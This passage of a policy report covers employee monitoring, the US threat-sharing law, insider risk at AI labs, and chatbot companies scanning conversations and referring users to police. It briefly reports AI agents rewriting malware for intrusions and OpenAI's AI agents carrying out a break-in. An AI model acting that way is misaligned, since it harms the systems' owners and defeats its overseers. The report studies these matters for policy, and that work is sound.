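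## Monitoring of computer networks and staff

Office work leaves more detailed records than a drive past a street camera, because most of it passes through computers the employer owns. Those records are also one of the main defences against AI-run intrusions. Antivirus software traditionally looks for known malicious code, so it can miss malware that AI agents keep rewriting, as the Russian espionage group's agents did. An intruder with a stolen password may not need malware. Defenders therefore look for unusual behaviour, which requires a record of what everyone usually does.

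### What defenders record

A traffic log lists which computer connected to which address, when, and how much data it sent. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the log doesn't hold page content, but it usually shows the name of the site. To see the content, a company can install its own digital certificate on staff laptops. A server on the company's network then decrypts each connection, scans it for malware or leaking files, and encrypts it again before passing it on. The employee's browser still shows a secure connection.

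Software on each laptop records which programs run, which files the user opens and which USB drives they plug in. Sign-in logs record the account, time, place and device. In SecurityWeek's *Surveillance*, Ensar Seker, security chief at SOCRadar, says many organisations already track these things along with door badge use and productivity. AI tools now also analyse keystrokes, webcam footage and the mood of messages, and are meant to predict who is a security threat or about to resign. Seker thinks it is often necessary to monitor systems, but that monitoring people's psychology raises serious ethical and legal concerns.

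Staff who delegate work to AI agents create another log. To catch an attacker who has hijacked an agent, a company needs to record the agent's actions, its exchanges with the employee and often its written reasoning. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI, another security firm, told SecurityWeek that a company can use a reasoning log to reconstruct everything the agent touched. He would delete these records once the company knows the activity was harmless, unless a rule requires it to keep them.

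Behaviour scores are meant to pick out the few events that deserve a person's attention. The simplest kind compares an employee with their own past:

**score = (today's value − usual value) ÷ usual day-to-day variation**

If an engineer usually opens 200 files a day, with a typical variation of 50, then opening 450 gives a score of 5, which is very unusual. The score can't show whether she is stealing the files or preparing to hand over a project.

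False positives also increase as a company measures more things. Suppose software checks 20 unrelated habits of each employee, and each habit has a 1% chance of looking odd on a normal day. The chance that at least one looks odd is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A company with 5,000 innocent employees would get about 910 alerts a day. If its security team can investigate only 20 alerts a day, the team has to raise the alert thresholds and will then miss more real attacks.

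Scores probably work better against outsiders than against staff. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account and starts exploring the network at 3 a.m. behaves very differently from the engineer, while a dishonest engineer may only need to open files they already use for work. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), from the American national laboratory PNNL, considers AI for round-the-clock monitoring at nuclear sites, but notes that the signs of an insider are subtle and that data on real cases is scarce. Without that data, a company can't measure how many insiders its scores would miss.

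### One employee's day

Ana is an engineer at an AI company and uses her work laptop for everything. In the morning she fills in a form for a fertility clinic and later works from its waiting room. At lunch she reads a union's guide to organising and writes a leaflet. In the evening she rereads worrying safety test results, then writes to a journalist through a newspaper's website.

| Layer | Her health | The union | The journalist |
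|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic logs | The clinic's name and the time of her visit to its site | The union's name, and which colleagues visited the same site | The newspaper's name, but not the page |
| Decrypted web traffic | Her answers on the form | The pages she read | The message itself |
| Device activity | The name of any letter she downloads | The leaflet's file name, and whether she printed it | The test results she opened, and any copies |
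| Sign-ins | A connection from the clinic's network | Very little | An evening login to a project she rarely uses |
| Behaviour score | Perhaps a drop in activity during treatment | Perhaps a burst of messages to new contacts | A high score for unusual files |

The less intrusive layers of monitoring reveal much more when combined. A visit to a newspaper's website isn't suspicious by itself, because half the office may read it. But if the device log shows that Ana opened the test results ten minutes before the visit, someone investigating a leak has reason to suspect her. If she used her own phone on a mobile network, the message would not appear in the company's traffic logs, but the device log would still show which results she had opened.

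### How threat data reaches the government

Most of these records stay with the employer. A few go to other companies and to government as "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of an attacker's server, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the subject line of a fraudulent email. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share these indicators. Under the Act, a company may monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Act also bars lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules.

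Before sharing an indicator, the company has to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, by reviewing the indicator or running it through software. This duty covers only what the company "knows at the time of sharing" to be personal, so a filter that misses a name doesn't necessarily put the company in breach. The company can leave in personal information that is directly related to the threat, such as the email address of an accountant whose account a criminal hijacked to send malware.

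The U.S. Code lets the government use the data it receives not only for cybersecurity but also against specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and serious threats to children. Agencies can also use the data to investigate and prosecute fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The espionage chapter includes offences that prosecutors have used against officials who gave secrets to journalists. State and local governments may use the data for the same purposes, but no government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, apart from rules specifically about cybersecurity. Congress debated and passed these wider uses openly, so they aren't function creep in the strict sense, but an employee whose details end up in an indicator may not know that the law allows these uses.

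Much of the sharing goes through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system run by the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Software checks for possible personal information and sends anything it finds to a person for review, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The system handled about 10.3 million indicators and defensive measures in 2024, about 28,000 a day. If the software referred 1% of them, reviewers would have about 280 to check every day.

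### What the audits found

Official audits report almost no privacy problems, but they depend heavily on agencies' own accounts. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) covers seven agencies in 2023 and 2024. Officials at all seven said they had shared no personal information unrelated to a threat, received no notices about a failure to remove such information, and seen no harm to Americans' privacy. The inspectors also tested examples where they thought it necessary.

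The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) sampled 17 unclassified items a year to test whether CISA had classified them correctly and shared them on time. For personal information, DHS OIG reports only what CISA's officials said, which was that any they had found was directly related to a threat. The clean result therefore means that the agencies know of no breach of the rule, though the shared material may still contain personal information.

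The Act also requires the inspectors to report how often the government has used shared data to prosecute the permitted offences. The Justice Department doesn't keep count, because a case may draw on many sources. Senior prosecutors told auditors that they couldn't recall using such data as evidence in court. That is mildly reassuring, although a tip can start an investigation without appearing at trial.

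An earlier audit found that the Defense Department's policies for 2017 and 2018 fell short of the requirements for protecting and removing personal information, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Flagged for Problems with Cyber Threat Data Sharing*. In the 2025 report, the inspectors judged the department's policies sufficient.

The security benefit is uneven. The number of participants in the automated system fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, and a single private cybersecurity platform supplied 89% of the 2024 public collection. One Treasury security team said it received warnings from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Some private participants told the homeland security inspector that the system was useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants he approached replied. The law firm Wiley Rein makes a stronger case for the Act as a whole in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015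 Through September* (2026), crediting the Act with a better response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks.

### A law renewed in short instalments

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, under its ten-year sunset clause, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026. After a second brief lapse, President Trump signed an extension on February 3 that ran until the end of September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date. The extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

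Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore their protection, so the lapse is weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do. CISA had no immediate plans to shut down the automated system even if the law lapsed. The Act's rules continue to apply to information obtained before the Act expires, so the sunset clause doesn't by itself force agencies to delete anything.

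A third extension keeps the law in force until December 11, 2026, six days after the date of writing. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a provision in the House's defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The bill's future is uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing a temporary funding measure on December 4, which would last until late March. The last such measure extended the law, so this one could too.

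AI has strengthened the argument for renewing the Act. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, depends on the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. The sunset clause has given him leverage to demand changes, but so far Congress has extended the Act without adding new privacy rules.

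### AI laboratories as workplaces

AI companies have an unusually strong reason to watch their own staff. A trained model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" and recommends that companies let fewer people access them and set up programmes against insider threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights from insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

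Some of this protection requires little surveillance. Weights are large files, and a company can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. A one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second, so the company would have time to notice the transfer without reading anyone's email. Research ideas are harder to protect, because a valuable training method may fit into a single message. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. It suggests security clearances for researchers in sensitive roles, or narrower background checks for links to foreign intelligence.

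RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the earlier work to algorithmic insights and lists 44 ways to steal them. It mainly recommends compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information their work requires. Its higher security levels also require more isolated systems and more intensive checks on staff. Companies would therefore have to intrude more on their employees as they prepared for more capable spies.

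OpenAI has already encountered this danger. On September 30, 2026, the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers the following week and charged him with trying to intercept conversations, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

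The conference room had no camera when someone installed the device, but cameras elsewhere showed the engineer near it nearly a dozen times that month. Security staff later found a bag containing his identification and a second recorder. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that prosecutors also cite his use of a workplace tool to gather information about the offices, and prompts about building a recorder from a chatbot account tied to his spouse. Most of this evidence came from following up a physical discovery. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a behaviour score had flagged him beforehand, so the case is better evidence for keeping some records to search after an incident than for constantly scoring everyone.

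*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Five people said most of the company's code was in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their job. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls and invests heavily in security. One source said the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August to improve security infrastructure.

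The main weakness these employees described was too much access, which a company can reduce without recording more about anyone's behaviour. But compartmentalising projects also weakens public accountability, because engineers can't raise the alarm about work that is hidden from them.

### The danger to whistleblowers

Logs that help identify a thief can also identify a whistleblower, because both may open files outside their usual work and send information to outsiders. They differ in their motives and in who receives the information. Reuters learned about the warnings at OpenAI from people familiar with them, and an insider-threat team could easily treat such a conversation with a journalist as a leak. As early as 2024, OpenAI advertised for an investigator to combine data from different sources and conduct discreet inquiries with the legal and personnel departments, according to MSPoweruser's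 *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", after an investigation into how they handled sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

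OpenAI denied this. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. It gave no details of the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right or whether monitoring played any part. The dispute could still make other employees more cautious, because they know their employer holds the logs and decides what counts as sensitive.

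### How monitoring affects conduct and trust

Research on other workplaces suggests that monitoring can deter a specific offence but is a poor way to improve performance in general. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag likely theft by staff. Theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose. But *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples and found that monitoring increased stress, with no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

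Monitoring can even encourage misconduct. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) found that monitored people were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. These studies mostly concern everyday performance and petty offences, so they can't show whether monitoring would deter a spy. They do suggest that an AI company that secretly watches everyone could weaken the loyalty it relies on to stop leaks.

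### Limits in employment law

American employers have wide freedom to monitor staff. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids unauthorised interception of messages, but has broad exceptions for business purposes and for consent, which employers usually obtain through the employment contract. Because staff who refuse may lose the job, a compliance specialist quoted by SecurityWeek calls this consent "paperwork under pressure". He would instead require employers to prove that an automated assessment was accurate and fair before using it to dismiss or demote someone.

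Federal labour law forbids most private employers from spying on union organising. An employer that keeps a general security log can argue that it wasn't spying on anyone in particular, and workers may find it hard to prove that a manager searched the log for organisers. The 2015 Act doesn't authorise such a search, because it permits monitoring only for cybersecurity purposes.

European employers need a clearer justification. The EU's data protection law requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, and regulators rarely accept that an employee's consent is freely given. Employers may check email for security or to investigate misconduct, but not out of curiosity. The EU also bans most emotion recognition at work. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind all EU members, sided with a man whose employer had read his private messages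 and fired him, because Romania's courts had not checked whether the company had warned him in advance or could have used a less intrusive method. Under this approach, decrypting all of Ana's web traffic would be much harder to defend than logging access to model weights.

Whistleblower laws limit what an employer may do with what it learns from monitoring. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't list journalists among the recipients. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, which would be of little use if the security team could trace reports through its logs.

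## AI companies that read users' conversations and alert the police

OpenAI uses software to scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence. Its staff read some of the conversations that the software flags, and the company reports a few to the police. Anthropic does much the same with Claude. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, whereas an employer might monitor a few thousand staff through their laptops. Many ChatGPT users also tell it things they would never put in a work email.

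American law mostly lets companies decide whether to make a police referral, meaning an unprompted report of a user to the police. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to volunteer a user's data in an emergency but sets no safety standard for doing so, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Companies therefore write their own rules for these referrals.

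### From a message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company finds threats. Classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones) check what users write and how they behave. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and are slower. OpenAI doesn't say whether a fast classifier scans everything first and a reasoning model then reviews whatever it flags, though that would be the obvious arrangement. The second automated review would leave fewer conversations for people to read.

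Trained staff then read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the alert, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, where mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not report self-harm to the police, according to Huxiu.

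Some responses are milder than a ban. ChatGPT may direct a distressed user to a helpline, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents without showing them the conversation. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company announced another such measure on October 30, 2026: ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs. The company also said it was working on ways to end conversations fixated on violence. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal against a referral to the police. Such an appeal would achieve little once the police had the conversation.

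The number of conversations that staff read depends on the software's error rate. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and over three months the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them. Staff would read the conversations of 50,000 harmless people. If they made 200 referrals, that would be 250 harmless people per referral. Neither company publishes the real figure, so outsiders can't tell how many private conversations staff read for each referral.

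Anthropic's threshold is harder to state because the company has published more than one. Its privacy policy of September 2026 allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. When a government asks for data without a warrant or subpoena, Anthropic provides it only in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. The privacy policy is much broader because it covers property and doesn't mention imminence. A user who read both documents would struggle to predict what the company would report.

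### How long the companies keep conversations

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the data retention periods for ordinary users. A deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days. But if automated systems flag the chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A flag alone is enough to trigger the longer period, so a novelist may lose the ability to erase a murder scene that a classifier has flagged.

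For its most capable models, Anthropic has also extended retention to businesses that had paid for "zero data retention", under which it kept no record of their prompts. Since June 2026, it has stored prompts and replies for these models for 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through, and each could look harmless by itself.

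That is a good reason to keep data for a short time, and the policy has some protections. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open the stored conversations, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic has since softened the rule. *Covered Models* says eligible customers can temporarily return to zero retention for internal uses while the company introduces a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Ordinary users, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, have the least choice.

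### What the published counts show

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to report regularly from early 2027. For now, outsiders cannot tell whether referrals have risen, how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many were visited by police over a joke.

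Both companies publish more about requests from governments. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives its latest totals, and its earlier reports show how fast they have grown. Some requests are for account details, such as a name or an email address, and others are for content, meaning the conversations themselves.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
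|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. But referrals may already be the more common way for conversations to reach the police. Governments asked for content 146 times in the first half of 2026, or about 73 times a quarter, while OpenAI volunteered more than 200 reports in the following quarter. The comparison is inexact because the periods differ and a referral may contain only part of a conversation. A company can decide on its own to make a referral, without the warrant that a government normally needs to demand content.

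OpenAI seems to apply a stricter standard when police request user data than when it decides for itself to alert them. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Some of the others may have named accounts that didn't exist, so OpenAI did not necessarily refuse to disclose data in nine genuine emergencies.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many users it refers to the police. Its *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, covering every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. Users appealed 398,000 of these bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about one appeal in nine. This rate roughly indicates how often a second review changes a decision, although people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. When Anthropic refers a user to the police, the second review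 is the police investigation.

### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest pressure on companies to report more comes from a case in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in north-eastern British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager there who had been discussing gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but did not tell the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its test for a referral.

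More damagingly, British Columbia alleges in its later lawsuit that the reviewers thought the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leadership decided against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Wall Street Journal had reported similar claims from whistleblowers. If these claims are right, the software and the reviewers both worked as intended, and better detection would not have changed the outcome.

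On February 10, 2026, the shooter killed her mother and her 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five children and an education assistant before killing herself. Another 25 people were injured, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only after the police released her name, and it then gave that account to the police. The company had considered her dangerous enough to ban, but its system for catching banned users who came back had missed her. The ban also didn't alert anyone who could have visited her.

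In her letter of February 26, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring users to police more flexible. OpenAI no longer requires that a user discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers a referral. She wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

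The letter says the work with outside experts on these criteria began "several months ago", which suggests it started before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI apparently hadn't applied them to people it had banned under the old ones. Rechecking old bans would be an easy improvement, because the company has already flagged the accounts and wouldn't need to scan anyone new. But it would give OpenAI a reason to keep flagged conversations longer.

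OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, and families of the victims began suing the company days later. On September 21 British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit in San Francisco. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence, of selling a defective product and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and changes to ChatGPT.

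The province also wants the conversations. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting but refused to show them to the provincial government. Until a court orders their release, the public can't judge whether the warning signs were as clear as the lawsuit claims. OpenAI has cited the shooter's privacy as a reason for not calling the police in 2025, but its privacy policy at the time allowed it to share data to protect the public.

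### Arrests that followed a referral

One referral in Florida worked roughly as supporters of such referrals hope. In spring 2026 a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he would kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. Detectives checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her from a series of temporary phone numbers and that she had saved screenshots. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

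By the time the police arrested him, they had, besides the chat log, a named victim who was afraid of him and could confirm the harassment. The log contained only his side of the conversation, so a reader couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had calmed him down, encouraged him or asked the question he was answering.

The evidence in a second Florida case looks weaker. On September 26, 2026, a woman in Lee County told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, a reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and the court recorded a felony charge on September 30. She told investigators that she used Claude as a kind of diary and reportedly denied planning an attack, according to *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie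 z chatbotem*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

Reporting her is easy to defend, because a threat against a named building followed by talk of a new gun would worry most people. The charge is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware notes that Florida's law covers written threats sent in any way that lets another person view them. If she wrote only for herself, that other person may have been Anthropic's reviewer, in which case the monitoring helped turn a private entry into a crime. Unlike a threat to a sheriff's office on a public website, which is meant to frighten someone, the same words in a diary may be a plan or just anger.

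Two other referrals from August 2026 ended differently. In San Antonio, Texas, police arrested a 22-year-old man after the FBI forwarded them an Anthropic chat about shooting at an elementary school. In San Francisco, a user told Claude he had bought a rifle, and he threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest or charge the user.

The users in these cases were accused of stalking or of threatening to shoot people, which police dealt with long before chatbots. None of the cases involved a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a drone. The companies justify their monitoring partly by the unusual dangers of AI, but it has become a source of tips about ordinary violence. Many people would support that use, but it means the case for scanning everyone's conversations depends much less on how capable the models are.

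### Who should have a duty to warn

AI companies that find threats in users' conversations are usually compared with therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that a therapist who believes a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. If a psychologist has this duty, it seems odd for a company with a written record of a similar threat to be free to do nothing.

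The case also shows the limits of a warning. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student, found him rational and let him go. British Columbia's lawsuit asserts that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy" in Tumbler Ridge. That is possible, but the call would have come eight months before the shooting, and officers would have needed grounds to take action that still had an effect in February.

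*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, argues for a law requiring companies to report serious threats. It concedes that such a law might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it wasn't clear that harm was imminent. It also accepts that police visits can frighten people and end in serious harm, and proposes that experts screen each case first.

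American law already requires companies to report the child abuse images they find, which offers a precedent for compulsory reporting of threats. OpenAI sent 126,597 such image reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching files against known images, which leaves a reviewer little to interpret. But there is no list of known threats, so a reviewer has to decide whether a user means what they typed. A company that faced a fine for each missed threat would probably send the police many more doubtful cases.

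The lawsuits already push companies to report more users to the police. British Columbia's suit followed 37 others in the United States over Tumbler Ridge. A mistaken referral carries less legal risk for the company, because an innocent person whom the police question is much less likely to win damages and may never find out who reported them.

Therapists also work under constraints that reviewers at AI companies don't share. A therapist has met the patient, holds a licence that a board can take away, and must normally keep what the patient says confidential. A reviewer sees text from someone they can't question. OpenAI's Brian Fishman told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts on the company's legal team make the judgement calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. These experts may be very good at it, but no outside body licenses them for this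 work or hears complaints about a particular decision.

Bias is another risk, and the companies' figures can't reveal it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was African American. The study tested simpler systems than those in use today and concerned insults instead of threats, but similar bias could still affect people who write in dialect, quote violent lyrics or use a second language. A company could test for this by comparing how often referrals of different groups lead to nothing, but it would need to learn the outcomes from the police.

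Companies can also reduce danger without telling anyone about the user, by refusing dangerous requests. Head Topics reports that the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information about launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. A mistaken refusal only leaves an innocent user without an answer. But refusing does not stop someone who already has a gun, so it would not have been enough in Tumbler Ridge.

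### Whether people stop asking

The best-known evidence that surveillance leads people to censor themselves comes from Wikipedia. Penney (*Chilling Effects*, 2016) counted views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and Al-Qaeda, between January 2012 and August 2014. Views fell abruptly after June 2013, when the press published Edward Snowden's first disclosures about the NSA, and then continued to decline. The drop was roughly 20 to 30%, depending on how it was measured. Views of comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not fall in the same way.

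The timing is suggestive, but some of the decline may have been public interest in terrorism returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Page counts can't show who stopped reading or why. A separate study makes the result more believable. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker used Google data from several countries and found that after the disclosures people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

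There is less direct evidence about chatbots. The effect could be larger because a chatbot user reveals much more than a reader of Wikipedia, often including their name and state of mind. But many people seem to forget that anyone else could be reading, which could make the effect smaller. The man in the first Florida case typed his plans for weeks, and a student at the University of Missouri asked ChatGPT whether he would go to jail for damaging 17 parked cars. Investigators found the student's conversation on his phone, which he had let them search, according to The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*.

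Safety would also suffer if people stopped confiding in chatbots. The AZB mentions an Australian study which found that children may be more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. Someone with violent thoughts may also find it easier to tell a chatbot first, and the chatbot can urge them to get help. Huxiu warns that fear of being reported could lead such people to hide their thoughts. This fear would probably most deter people who worry about their thoughts, while a determined attacker can run an open-weight model at home, where no company reads the conversations.

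### Stored conversations in court

Courts can order a company to hand over stored conversations even in civil cases. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models without permission. The newspaper wanted to check users' conversations to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced its journalism.

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but for more than four months it had to keep them. The order did not cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended in late September, but it still had to hold the ones it had already saved.

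In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations, after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike the target of a wiretap.

The court protected the users to some extent. The newspaper's lawyers could not publish the logs, and nobody was looking for a particular person. But removing names and addresses doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because someone asking for advice may describe their job, town and illness in a single message.

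Other litigants can ask for the records of one named person. OpenAI (2026) tells lawyers how to serve a civil subpoena for user data, and says it will notify the user first where the law allows. A former business partner or an employer in a dispute over dismissal might try this. Their success will depend on the court, on privacy law, and on whether the conversation still exists. A request for the prompts that Anthropic now stores for 30 days to catch people attacking its strongest models could likewise succeed only while those prompts still exist.

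## Identity checks and the tracking of computing power

A stored conversation is much more useful to an investigator or litigant when the company knows who wrote it. An email address may be enough to open an ordinary account, but sellers of things an attacker could use increasingly run know-your-customer checks, in which they verify a buyer's legal identity before granting access.

### Vetted access to powerful models

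OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security researchers capabilities the company withholds from ordinary accounts. Individual applicants go through government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a hardware security key, a small device for signing in. Biometric Update says the key became compulsory on September 1, 2026, while OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives existing members until October 1. Members without a key keep access to ChatGPT but lose the extra capabilities.

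The key stops a thief from taking over a vetted account and reveals almost nothing about its owner. The ID check is more intrusive because it attaches a legal name to the account's activity, which for a security researcher can include unpublished flaws in a client's systems. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, so their requests can also show who hired them.

Organisations apply separately, through OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber*, where they state whether they are a government body and how they will use the model professionally. OpenAI doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. A criminal can borrow an accomplice's identity or run an open-weight model without an identity check. The checks probably help more after an incident, when investigators need a name. They are hardest on lawful researchers who work under a pseudonym. Anthropic's verification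 programme for biologists raises the same problem.

### Orders of synthetic DNA

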